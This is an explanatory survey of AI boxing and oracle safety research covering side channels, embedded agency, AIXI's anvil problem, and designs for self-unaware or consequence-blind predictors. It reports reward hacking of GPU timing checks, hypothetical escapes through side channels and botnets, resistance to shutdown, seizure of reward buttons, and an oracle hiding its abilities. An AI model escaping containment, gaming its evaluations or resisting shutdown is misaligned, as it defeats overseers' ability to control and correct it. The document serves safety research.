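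In most AI training, the score depends on what a system outputs, and engineers design digital hardware so that small physical variations don't change the output. Two versions of a language model that gave the same answers would receive the same reward even if one of them made the power supply hum. Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio show that a search can exploit physical effects its designers left out when those effects change the score. They therefore don't show that ordinary training would teach a system to use the side effects of its hardware, however capable it became. The search needs no self-model to exploit such effects, and the radio's ten transistors certainly had none.

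### Finding the same effects by reasoning

Lampson used his knowledge of how computers worked to list the covert channels he could think of, without needing an evolutionary search. An AI that knew enough physics and computer science could do the same without ever having been rewarded for using a side channel. It might not even have to work the effects out, because researchers have published descriptions of many of them. But it would need a self-model to apply this general knowledge to the particular machine it was running on.

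Knowing that an effect exists is not enough to control it. According to Thompson, a human designing an evolved circuit on paper would need equations for the detailed electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the system. He considered this impractical, which is why engineers divide circuits into parts and restrict how the parts can interact. A more capable AI might manage larger calculations, but it would also need measurements to learn how its own chip differed from others of the same model.

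A boxed system with access to a clock could learn something about how its own work affects the computer. Finding out whether a signal had reached anyone outside would be harder, because the system would have to recognize a response in its inputs. Reasoning can replace the long process of selection in finding a possible effect, but an effect that varies from one chip to the next still requires physical feedback. Coarser effects, such as the slowdown in Lampson's example, require much less feedback.

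### AI training that measures real hardware

Some recent AI training does provide physical feedback. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most modern AI. The model's reward depended on how much faster each program ran than a standard version on a real Nvidia A100 GPU. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a model can run its programs on a GPU and receives a reward between −1 and 3 for their correctness and speed.

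Running time is a physical measurement, but the gains from this training carried over to other hardware much better than the evolved oscillators did, evidently because the model had learned mostly general ways to speed up a program. The programs that Li and colleagues optimized for the A100 ran on average 3.12 times as fast as the standard versions on that chip, and between 2.38 and 3.85 times as fast on four other types of GPU. A few very large improvements raise these averages; the median speedup was 1.42 times on the A100 and between 1.18 and 1.34 times on the others.

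The scoring method also discouraged dependence on one chip. Li and colleagues found that the same program's running time varied considerably between measurements, which made the reward unreliable. They gave each program its own GPU, ran it repeatedly for 30 minutes, and discarded results that varied too much. If a program seemed unusually fast, they tested it again on a different GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 percent. Thompson had proposed testing on several chips for much the same reason.

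The loopholes the model did find were in software. In early training, 82 of the 250 programs exploited a flaw in the timing software, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall with no improvement in the actual computation. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU programs written by AI agents, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for exploiting the evaluation. The most common exploit was calculating with less numerical precision than the task required. Others interfered with the timing software or reused earlier results.

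None of the exploits in these two papers relied on heat, radio waves or electrical interference. This is only weak evidence that such effects are out of reach, because the checks mainly targeted software tricks. But it fits the argument about selection, because a program can gain far more by fooling the timer than by exploiting a tiny electrical effect, and the averaging removes most small physical differences.

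Another difference from the circuit experiments is that this training bases the reward on the programs the model writes, whereas Thompson's search tested the evolving circuit itself. A radio signal given off by the model's own computation while it was writing would not affect the reward. The model may still learn a great deal about how GPUs behave, and it probably runs on GPUs itself. The training could therefore teach it about its own hardware without ever rewarding it for using a side channel.

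## What does the embedded-agency critique say about boxes and oracles?

The embedded-agency critique is that the standard mathematical models of an intelligent agent place the agent outside its world, which makes them a poor guide to a capable system that is physically inside it. Bensinger (2014) made the case as a dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*. Soares (2015) restated it as two unsolved mathematical problems in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, and Demski and Garrabrant widened it into a survey. The last two texts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. None of the three is mainly about containment, so most of the conclusions about boxes and oracles come from applying their arguments.

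### Learning about a world that contains the learner

Soares starts from a problem that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. The environment can be any program that prints one bit per turn, and the learner must give a probability for the next bit. Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every such program and weights each by its length, as AIXI does. It discards the programs that have printed a wrong bit and predicts with the rest. As in Hutter's model, the learner is outside the environment, but here it only observes.

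Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and runs its calculations. Soares found it hard even to state the problem precisely. Solomonoff could test a learner against every program, but almost none of those programs contain the learner, and nobody had satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain one. It was also unclear how to score a learner whose surroundings can alter its internals. A comment under *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Bensinger's preceding post, adds the open question of how a system should update its beliefs when nothing fixes in advance which events count as its sensory input.

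The learner's size is another problem. Suppose a learner considers only programs that run for at most a million steps per turn. Working through them all takes the learner more than a million steps per turn. Any world that contains the learner must do at least that much calculation, so the learner never considers such a world. Soares points out that it therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

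Soares also describes a game that Hutter's model can't represent. An agent faces a safe with ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the safe and take all ten. A thermometer on the safe destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Two agents might both choose to crack the safe, but one calculates efficiently and stays cool while the other calculates wastefully and overheats. In Hutter's model, the environment receives only their actions, so it can't score them differently.

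Heat is an undeclared output in this game, so the claim that the channels are closed is false there. To play well, the agent also needs a model of itself, because it has to know how its hardware turns calculation into heat.

### The anvil problem

Since AIXI has no hypothesis about a world that could alter it, it plans as though it will always keep choosing actions in the same way. This leads to the anvil problem. If an anvil is about to land on its hardware, AIXI predicts some continuation of what it has seen so far. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, perhaps more clearly without a dirty camera lens in the way. Because AIXI can't represent its own destruction, it has no reason to avoid the anvil unless it happens to predict lower rewards for some other reason.

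In *The Problem with AIXI*, a critic, Rob, debates a fictional defender of AIXI, Xia, who proposes a series of repairs. One is to let AIXI observe its own transistors through a scanner. Rob replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings without treating its decisions as depending on those transistors, because its formula for choosing actions stays the same whatever the scanner shows.

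Xia also suggests punishing AIXI whenever it goes near something dangerous. This might work for hazards that the programmers recognize, but AIXI would be learning to predict the programmers rather than the hazards. It would have no reason to avoid a hazard they would miss, and it might learn that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button.

Another repair is to add a special symbol for death, which no other symbol can follow. Rob objects that AIXI would give little weight to hypotheses that predict this symbol. A program that reproduces AIXI's whole history and then switches to an unfamiliar symbol needs extra instructions for the switch. If these take 20 bits, the program gets about a millionth (2^−20) of the weight of one that continues without switching. Both programs fit everything AIXI has seen, so before the anvil falls, AIXI can't tell from its observations which is right.

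Wyeth and Hutter explain that models of this kind often have a gap in their probabilities because the interaction may stop. But nothing in the formula connects this stopping with damage to a particular computer.

Readers of the post raised objections that are harder to dismiss than Xia's. One imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places, all sharing data. Each time a machine broke, AIXI would lose the ability to see and act there, and it could learn by ordinary induction to protect the remaining machines. Another reader remarked that small children would also maim themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger conceded that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually formed one. The argument is therefore stronger as an account of what AIXI's formula leaves out than as a prediction of how such a system would behave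 after long experience.

An agent that can't represent its own hardware can still be dangerous. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, with enough data, AIXI would learn about the people who press its reward button, then try to seize the button and neutralize anyone who might stop it. It could attempt this through its declared outputs without representing itself as a computer. However, Bensinger expected such agents to be bad at improving themselves, because they can't represent a change to their hardware as a change to their future decisions. He also doubted that they would undergo an intelligence explosion.

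Removing the blind spot would give the operators a different problem. Bensinger notes that an agent with a realistic view of itself has a reason to avoid destruction under almost any goal, because it can do little for the goal afterwards. A boxed AI would have the same reason to avoid being switched off or reset. An agent that knows enough to avoid the anvil may therefore resist a shutdown that an agent indifferent to the anvil might allow.

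### The critique applied to the locked room

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts on the game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same kind of parts. She can think about and improve herself, and she has no well-defined inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant sort the puzzles about Emmy into four areas: embedded world-models, decision theory, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

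The computer in the locked room, which forecasts the city's electricity demand, is in Emmy's position. Its chips obey the same physical laws as the walls, the printer and the clerk, and nothing in those laws separates the inside of the box from the outside. A wall keeps something in only if its material blocks it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent made of ordinary parts can be changed like anything else. Containing the computer therefore depends on the room's particular materials and wiring, which somebody has to check.

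The computer is also too small to hold a complete model of the world, which would have to include the computer itself in full detail. Researchers who study embedded world-models ask how an agent can reason well without such a model. Solomonoff's learner assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. If none is, it is guaranteed only that its total predictive score will fall behind that of any hypothesis by at most log(1/p), where p is the probability it first gave that hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that started at 1 in 1,024 can beat it by at most 10 bits, however many predictions they make. But the learner may still be badly calibrated, misjudge quantities it can't observe, or get causes wrong.

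An oracle's operators therefore can't conclude from its good forecasts that the computer has an accurate model of why demand rises, or of what would happen if the power company intervened. The size limit also helps the operators, because the computer can't have a complete model of its box and its guards either. Any plan to get past them would depend on approximations, though these might be good enough, since a burglar can open a lock without a complete model of it.

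Decision theory usually treats the world as a function of the agent's action, as a game is a function of the buttons Alexei presses. Physically, though, a computer's printout is just one effect of the current in its circuits, like its heat and hum. If the computer is deterministic, its program and inputs already fix what it will print.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can confuse an agent that reasons about itself. The agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and should take the ten. But if it is certain that it will take the five, taking the ten has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected result of taking the ten divides zero by zero. An agent that decides by searching for proofs can even prove that taking the ten would earn it nothing, and take the five as a result. The proof is valid because, in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.

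An oracle that compared possible answers would face a similar puzzle, since it will print only one of them. Humans make such choices without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to fail because they are bad at counterfactuals. Their remarks about copies matter more for containment. A world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which leaves the agent without well-defined inputs and outputs. For example, if a backup of the forecasting program runs in another building and receives the same question, both copies print the same answer, though only one printer is connected to the boxed machine.

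Robust delegation is the problem of handing a task to a more capable agent and having it pursue the original aim. In the room, the clerk's grades stand in for what the operators want. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent like AIXI does better by controlling its reward signal than by earning the reward. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, points out that a keyboard's input doesn't always come from a person. A cat may walk across it, and a filter that removes the cat's typing may also remove a strange but important message. Even if the untouched-computation claim holds, something other than the clerk may have done the typing.

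Part of the computer may also pursue an aim that the whole does not have. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of preventing this. A search for a program that forecasts well may find a mesa-optimizer, a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. The search selects it for its good forecasts, but its aim may be something other than forecasting well. If it knows about the selection process, it may forecast well only until the checks on its forecasts stop.

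This matters for any plan to test an AI in a box before releasing it. Demski and Garrabrant consider a simple test in which a program should print 1 forever and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The testers can't understand the code, so they can only watch what it prints. Some programs print 1 for an extremely long time before their first 0, and the longest such delay grows with the length of the program faster than any computable function. In the worst case, no practical trial is long enough. Testers who can examine an AI's workings are better off, but those who rely only on its answers are in a similar position to the testers in this example, even if the box is secure.

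Demski and Garrabrant say they are not linking each puzzle to a particular way that AI could fail. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using confused basic concepts of agency. Their survey gives reasons to distrust arguments that assume a boundary between the AI and the world, but it does not estimate how likely any particular box is to fail.

### From a false boundary to a system that knows it is false

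The boundary is physically false for every computer, however little the computer knows about itself. Demski and Garrabrant add that dualism is an approximation that is especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter. That is a claim about the framework researchers use. To conclude that a capable system will discover the truth about its own box, one needs further premises:

- The system's world-model can represent the system as a physical thing.
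- Its inputs contain evidence about its hardware and surroundings, such as a floor plan or a manual.
- It connects this evidence with itself. Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypotheses" for beliefs that link a system's own sensations and calculations to physical events. Without them, a computer could know all about a machine in the corner without concluding that the machine runs its own calculations.
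- Its training or its goals make such knowledge useful enough for it to acquire.

These premises all become more plausible as a system gets more general. A system that answers questions about engineering will probably learn how computers work, while one that only forecasts demand from past demand may never need to. Some designers hope to keep the premises from holding by building an oracle with no concept of itself. Even a system that satisfied all of them might be harmless, because knowing about its box would give it a reason to leave only if the box got in the way of one of its aims.

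In recent theoretical work on whether an ideal learner can represent itself, Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts what the environment will send back and treats its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" predicts the whole history, including its own actions, as if a single process had produced everything. They considered how it behaves in an environment that repeats the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. A person would see the rule within a few turns, but for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles on it.

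A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to one removes this failure in environments without randomness. The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the sequence of actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice.

They have more confidence in reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers constructed in 2015. It relies on a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device unrelated to question-answering AIs. The device answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it randomizes when a definite answer would create a paradox. An agent with this device can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. The AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses a more radical proposal. So not every ideal agent shares AIXI's inability to model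 itself. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how a learner smaller than its world should model itself.

### The boundary as a useful approximation

A defender of boxes can accept that the boundary isn't physically real and still use it as an approximation, as engineers use the ideal gas law although no gas is ideal. Wentworth has worked out what it would mean for such an approximation to be good. In this account, an agent appears only in a high-level summary of the world, not in a fully detailed description, much as an astronomer can describe a distant star by its mass, position and momentum and ignore the plasma inside it.

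Many noisy things, such as air and cabling, lie between a computer and anything far away, and they wipe out most of the fine detail. The computer's output is the information about it that still matters at a distance, and its input is the information about distant things that still matters to it. In the locked room, the printed forecast reaches the power company, but the voltage on a single transistor is lost. The boundary is real at this level of description, even though no line appears among the atoms. But what counts as "far away" depends on people's instruments. Someone with a sensitive receiver just outside the wall may pick up details that a clerk at the desk can't.

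The approximation works well for ordinary computers but is less reliable for containment. Demski and Garrabrant explain why in their discussion of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it. A relationship that holds for typical behavior can fail for behavior that a powerful search has selected. Suppose noise hides 999 out of every 1,000 patterns of electrical load that the computer could produce. Patterns produced at random would rarely leak information, but a computer that searched for and found a pattern the noise doesn't hide could leak information every time.

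Soares cites the evolved radio as an example of a search finding a strategy its designers hadn't considered. Treating an AI as separate from the machine and world around it may be a better approximation if the AI, unlike that search, gets no feedback from its hardware.

Better engineering might not make the boundary exact. A comment under *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* invokes physical universality, the property that any possible operation on a region can be carried out by arranging its surroundings in the right way. In a universe with this property, no wall can hold against every arrangement outside it. The comment calls it only "semi-plausible" that our universe is like this, and the necessary arrangement might require absurd precision. An engineer needs a wall that holds against likely events. Some researchers try to measure how nearly closed a boundary is, for instance by treating it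 as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between inside and outside.

### Moving the line

The position of the boundary may be partly a choice of description, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to compare the choices. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function from A × E to a set W of possible worlds. If the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e, the result is the world a · e. Within any one frame, the agent is cleanly separate from its environment and free to choose, but people can divide the same worlds between agent and environment in many ways.

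Suppose that the computer in the locked room prints either "high" or "low", and that the load on its power supply is either steady or variable. A variable load makes the street lamp flicker. There are four possible worlds:

| | Steady load, lamp steady | Variable load, lamp flickers |
|---|---|---|
| **Prints "high"** | World 1 | World 2 |
| **Prints "low"** | World 3 | World 4 |

The designers of the box would probably say that the agent chooses the word and that the power supply belongs to the environment, so the agent picks a row and the environment picks a column. An agent can ensure a result if one of its options produces that result whatever the environment does. This agent can ensure that the forecast is "high", because both worlds in the top row have that forecast. It can't ensure that the lamp flickers, because each row contains a world with a steady lamp.

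If we move the line so that the load is on the agent's side, the agent has four options, one for each combination of word and load, and the environment has only one state. The agent can then ensure a flicker, or any one of the four worlds, although the computer, the wiring and the lamp have not changed.

The right frame for the real computer depends on whether the system can vary its load independently of what it prints. Somebody would have to test that, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A frame that leaves out options the system has will make the box look safer than it is.

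A coarse description can also hide a leak. Suppose the designers record only the forecast, so that worlds 1 and 2 count as one world and worlds 3 and 4 as another. The two columns are then identical. Garrabrant and colleagues merge identical columns, which leaves a frame where only the printed word can vary. The closed-channels claim is true in this description only because the designers left out the lamp. A neighbor who watches the lamp can still tell worlds 1 and 2 apart.

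The boundary between agent and environment can also lie outside the box. Garrabrant and colleagues use frames to describe how several agents can form a larger one, as departments form a company. If the clerk carries out whatever the computer prints, the two together can ensure results that the computer couldn't ensure alone, such as an unlocked door. An oracle with obedient readers is likewise part of a larger agent, even if only its answers leave the room.

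## Would an oracle with no concept of itself be safe, and could one be built?

Both Chalmers and Babcock's group wanted to keep a contained AI ignorant of its surroundings, but this is hard with an oracle that answers questions about the real world. Some designers have therefore proposed an oracle that could know anything about computers, including the plan of its own building, without ever connecting this knowledge with itself. In Bensinger's terms, it would have no bridge hypotheses. These designs treat AIXI's blind spot about its own hardware as a safety feature.

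### An oracle certain that it affects nothing

In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) proposed an oracle that is certain it is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. It would believe that none of its actions could change the world it observes or its own internal state. SilentCal, an amateur contributor to LessWrong, rated the idea "likely wrong" but couldn't find the flaw.

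The certainty matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule multiplies a hypothesis's old probability by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. If the oracle gives zero probability to the hypothesis that its outputs affect anything, the product is always zero, so no observation can raise that probability.

An agent with this belief would suffer from the anvil problem and might eventually destroy itself. SilentCal argued that an oracle has few ways to do this and no strong reason to try. It could also answer questions without expecting its answers to have any effect, because its designers would make it value correct output for its own sake.

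SilentCal's main example is an accidental escape. The oracle needs the result of a calculation that would take too long on its own hardware. While working, it happens to exploit a side channel and creates a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which does the calculation and sends back the result. The oracle can't conclude that it caused this, so the closest explanation available is that the world contains another AI just like it, which has a physical computer and built the botnet. The oracle would even conclude that this other AI wrongly believes itself to be epiphenomenal.

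The false belief doesn't undo the escape, since the hijacked computers are still running. The belief is meant to keep the oracle from building another botnet on purpose, because the oracle sees no connection between its own actions and the computers it gained. For the same reason, the oracle wouldn't think of shutting the botnet down.

SilentCal's chief worry was that the oracle might cooperate with the AI it has imagined. Suppose an escape attempt uses one unit of the oracle's computing time, and an escape by the other AI would bring the oracle benefits worth ten units. An oracle that counts only the effects of its own actions won't try to escape, since it expects to lose one unit and gain nothing. It would benefit if the other AI tried, but that AI would reason the same way, so neither does. But the oracle could instead treat its own choice as evidence of what an AI just like it will choose.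 It would then expect a net gain of nine units from trying to escape. It would try, and might really get out, because the computer it thinks of as the other AI's is actually its own.

These two ways of reasoning are called causal and evidential decision theory. SilentCal expected the oracle to reason causally, as agents do in the published theory of reflective oracles, and thought that this kind of cooperation was harder to bring about than to prevent. That is less reassuring in light of later theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) found that ideal agents reason evidentially if they predict their own actions together with everything else in their universe. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A causal reasoner would betray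 even an exact copy of itself. The agents in this theory can cooperate with a copy, because each expects the other to choose as it does. Anyone who relied on SilentCal's design would have to keep the oracle from predicting itself in this way.

Whether the design works also depends on how the oracle learns. SilentCal thought it might work for an explicitly Bayesian system like AIXI, but not for one that tries things at random and repeats whatever gets results. Such a system, like the search that produced the evolved radio, doesn't need any belief about why something works. Even a Bayesian oracle might construct a subprocess that learns by trial and error, and the subprocess wouldn't share the oracle's belief.

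SilentCal didn't expect the belief to make the oracle's answers safe, and recommended a separate mechanism for that. One candidate is a counterfactual oracle, which tries to give the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it. This doesn't limit how the oracle uses its hardware to reach the answer, a limit SilentCal wanted to add.

### An oracle without an "I"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle with no concept of itself. He defined a self-unaware system as one whose world-model gives no special status to the system, any part of it or any of its consequences. If such a system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico and read news stories about an AI project there, it could learn everything the stories report, but its world-model would contain no concept of "me" to connect with the project.

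An oracle with no concept of itself doesn't think of itself as having inputs and outputs, so its operators can't just ask it a question. Instead, they would use ordinary software to search its world-model, for example to find the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The result might describe a scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and people would then try that combination.

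If the cure worked, the newspapers would report it, and the system would read about a famous oracle in Mexico. If it were then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might find that the most likely scenario is that the Mexican oracle supplies the cure. It would have to predict that oracle from the outside, and only roughly, because an exact simulation of itself would contain another simulation, and so on without end. Byrnes suggested avoiding the problem by asking for a cure invented by people with no access to AI oracles. Because a scenario might leave out an important detail, such as a plague caused by the treatment, he also proposed follow-up questions about side effects. He believed the answers would sometimes be wrong but never manipulative.

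In the comments, Byrnes argued that to steer the world, a system must know something about itself, such as that it has just written a 0 into a certain register, and what follows from that, such as that programmers read the register and change their behavior. One commenter considered removing from the data anything the system had influenced, but doubted that this could be done well. They had worked at a company whose anonymized customer records met the legal standard, yet could still be used to narrow a person's identity down to three people on average. Byrnes preferred to remove the self-knowledge. He hoped that engineers could mark some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, and then verify that the two never mix.

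Another commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knew how to build one. Knowledge of its own effect on the world often helps a predictor, so a powerful language model or a brain-like system might well acquire it. The commenter also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware.

Byrnes had offered Solomonoff's ideal learner as a clear example of a self-unaware system, writing that its model of the internet would never include the statement that it was a computer running Solomonoff induction. He later corrected this, because the learner chooses a prediction program, and it isn't obvious whether that program will be self-unaware. The learner can't include an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, but a program could still represent itself roughly, as people do, by assuming that it probably runs on some hardware.

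The correction applies to neural networks as well as to Solomonoff induction. The algorithm that trains a neural network is short and has no self-model, but the trained network may still have one. A large language model also has no labelled variables that engineers could sort into "world" and "self", so Byrnes's proposed check would need a different kind of system or a much better understanding of what the numbers in a network represent.

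Another objection was that harmful behavior doesn't require self-knowledge. Evolution has no concept of itself, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied by distinguishing systems that stumble on a useful action and repeat it, as a population of bacteria does, from systems that plan the action because they foresee its result. He conceded that any program might stumble on and repeat useful actions through physical effects its designers hadn't intended, but he considered only the planning kind of system unusually dangerous.

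The critic answered with a story about a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. By chance it finds a security flaw that gives it more memory, then a network connection that returns zeros, and eventually it floods every communication channel and kills all life on Earth. The critic admitted that this would take a lot of luck. The early steps are plausible, because each one is reinforced by immediately yielding more zeros. The later steps are much less plausible, because a disaster on that scale would probably require a plan that succeeds only after many unrewarded steps, and repetition is unlikely to produce one. Repetition could still create a leak in a box, as the evolved radio suggests.

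About two weeks after the original post, Byrnes replaced the proposal. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he wrote that cutting off a system's information about itself would probably make it worse at modeling the world, since knowing how it came to believe something is useful. He also now considered self-unawareness unnecessary. Operators could instead fix all the training data and their order beforehand, freeze the system after training, and use it only to answer questions about worlds without advanced AI. He later added that he was no longer excited about this direction either.

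### Whether a predictor would recognize itself

A debate that October took up the question Byrnes's critic had raised. Demski had written a story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would be a dualist by default. It might learn that the world contains an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that predictor like any other object. To have what John_Maxwell called an "ego", it would need special code to find itself in its own world-model. John_Maxwell offered the prize for the first crisp explanation of how a dualist predictor could go wrong.

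A commenter, evhub, replied that training itself could produce the ego. Machine learning tends to favor simple models. If the data force a network to model the Predict-O-Matic, the network contains the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that system. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, so training should favor this sharing, which evhub identifies as the ego.

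John_Maxwell objected that a program has no special access to its own workings. For example, a compression program doesn't compress its own source code unusually well just because it "already knows about itself". evhub thought the comparison failed for neural networks, because almost everything about how a network predicts is in the numbers that training adjusts, and the preference for simplicity applies to those numbers. John_Maxwell conceded that the machine might find some things about itself unusually easy to model, but said this wasn't the same as recognizing itself, just as someone can expect two staplers to work the same way without thinking they are the same stapler.

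The strength of evhub's argument depends on how much detail about the Predict-O-Matic the network needs to fit the data. Suppose the prediction machinery takes a million bits to describe. A network that needed a full description of the Predict-O-Matic would save almost a million bits by reusing its own machinery. But a network that only needed to represent the fact that the machine's forecasts are usually right could store that in a few dozen bits, so reuse would save little or nothing. Even where reuse saves many bits, John_Maxwell's point about the staplers still applies, because shared machinery doesn't by itself give the network the information that its next output will appear on the machine's screen.

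Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the two sides were assuming different kinds of training. John_Maxwell had in mind a predictor trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. Its predictions can't change those outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably stay dualist. But if the machine predicts future events and is then trained on what happens, its predictions can influence the outcomes that determine its score. Training would then favor a machine that took its own influence into account. John_Maxwell accepted that this could happen but regarded it as closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in the post. Finnveden replied that a team might set up such training without noticing the difference.

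Even a predictor that never recognizes itself can be unsafe. The commenter Bunthut imagined one with the rough belief that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecies lead to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how well the owner protects the records, which depends on what the box predicts. The predictor works out that the box would give a low probability, because a worried owner would buy paper and paperclips. It therefore gives a low probability, which makes the belief about the box true. The example shows that a crude outside description of the box can be enough to produce this behavior, but only if the predictor somehow acquires the belief about paperclips. Byrnes had dismissed a similar possibility for his oracle as a strangely specific error with no cause.

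Vanessa Kosoy's example requires no such belief. In it, a predictor pushes the world into one pattern without a self-model or any goal of doing so. Each day it must predict A or B. If it predicts A, A happens with 99 percent probability and B with 1 percent. If it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor's model leaves out the effect of its predictions and treats A as having a fixed daily probability. The predictor estimates this probability from past days and predicts A or B at random in the same proportions. If it predicts B on a fraction f of days, B happens on a fraction f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly larger. For example, if it predicts B on 50 percent of days, B happens on 50.5 percent. The predictor then raises its estimate for B, and in the long run it predicts B every day.

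### Caring about an answer or about its effects

A self-model gives a system the means to exploit its position in the world, but the system's preferences determine whether it has a reason to. Alignment researchers distinguish consequential preferences from structural ones. An agent with consequential preferences ranks its possible acts by what will happen afterwards, while an agent with structural preferences ranks the rules by which it could turn its internal states into acts. The second agent picks the rule f with the highest utility U(f) and, in internal state i, prints f(i). It behaves like an agent that cares only about performing the right act now.

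Suppose two oracles both want human approval. An oracle with consequential preferences might persuade its overseer that it is conscious and deserves high marks. The other, with structural preferences, adopts the decision rule its overseer would approve of most, so it has no direct reason to tamper with the marks. It might still adopt a rule that only looks safe. In the locked room, a forecasting computer with structural preferences could know that its electrical load makes the street lamp flicker and have no reason to use this knowledge. SilentCal's oracle, which values correct output for its own sake, already has something close to a structural preference. If that preference were secure, the oracle might not need the false belief.

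It is unclear how to train a system to have such a preference. Rewarding approved answers is consistent with a system that wants to give approved answers and with one that wants to bring about a world in which it gets approval. Both behave alike in training, so developers would have to look inside them to tell them apart. Structural preferences can also give an oracle a reason to consider the consequences of its answers. To rank its rules, an oracle may need to average over the questions it expects, and people's questions depend on how well it answers. It could therefore do better by hiding its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions.

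A structural preference also depends on the Cartesian boundary, because it is about the system's own decision rule. If the system came to regard itself as the whole universe, a preference about its own rule would become a preference about the state of the world. The system might also start to see becoming a different kind of agent as one of its possible actions.

### Does accurate prediction require a self-model?

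A good predictor of a world that contains AI will learn about AI systems, because its data mention them. But accuracy may not require it to learn that it is one of them. Suppose that whenever the computer in the locked room forecasts high demand for electricity, the power company asks factories to use less, which lowers demand by 50 megawatt-hours. If engineers train the computer only on records from before they installed it, knowing about itself can't improve its score. If they grade it on days when the company has read its forecasts, it scores better by allowing for the company's response.

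Even then, the computer could learn to lower its high forecasts by a fixed amount without representing the reason. But the company's response might vary with who was on duty, how the forecast was worded and what the computer had printed the day before. The more the response varied, the more the computer would gain from a world-model in which its forecast is a cause. So scoring a system on outcomes that its outputs influence pushes it towards a self-model, and the push is stronger the more that influence varies.

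Today's language models differ from a predictor trained on fixed data. Developers first train them to predict text, including text about language models, and then train them further with reinforcement learning, which scores what they write. Researchers would have to test whether the models have developed self-models, but nothing about this training favors a system that treats its own computation as separate from the world.

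Meulemans and colleagues made the idea that simplicity favors a self-model more precise. Their agents start with beliefs about whole universes that include the agent and, like Solomonoff's learner, give simpler hypotheses more weight. A universe with several similar agents is simpler to describe than one whose agents have nothing in common, because one description can cover much of what they do. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent therefore always treats its own behavior as carrying some information about its environment.

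This supports evhub's view that a preference for simplicity leads a system to use knowledge of itself to predict other things. It doesn't settle the debate about the Predict-O-Matic, because these agents predict their own actions by design, whereas John_Maxwell's machine has no reason to. The proof also shows only that the link between the agent and its environment is greater than zero, so the link might be very weak. Believing that similar agents behave similarly is also different from recognizing one of them as oneself.

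Another line of work no longer relies on the oracle lacking a self-model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system described as having "no situational awareness and no persistent goals". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a formal safety argument for the same design that doesn't require it to lack situational awareness. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but they rule out any training signal that favors a predictor because of those effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) had described a similar aim, a "consequence-blind" oracle that ignores the consequences of a prediction when choosing it.

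In this scheme, the developers train each predictor on a fixed dataset and choose between versions only by how well each fits that data. They may add the observed effects of a predictor's answers to the data for a future training run, but may not use them to adjust or select the current predictor. The predictor keeps no memory between questions. These rules remove the feedback that Finnveden identified as favoring a non-dualist machine. The predictor could still learn about itself from its data, but training wouldn't reward it for using that knowledge to steer events.

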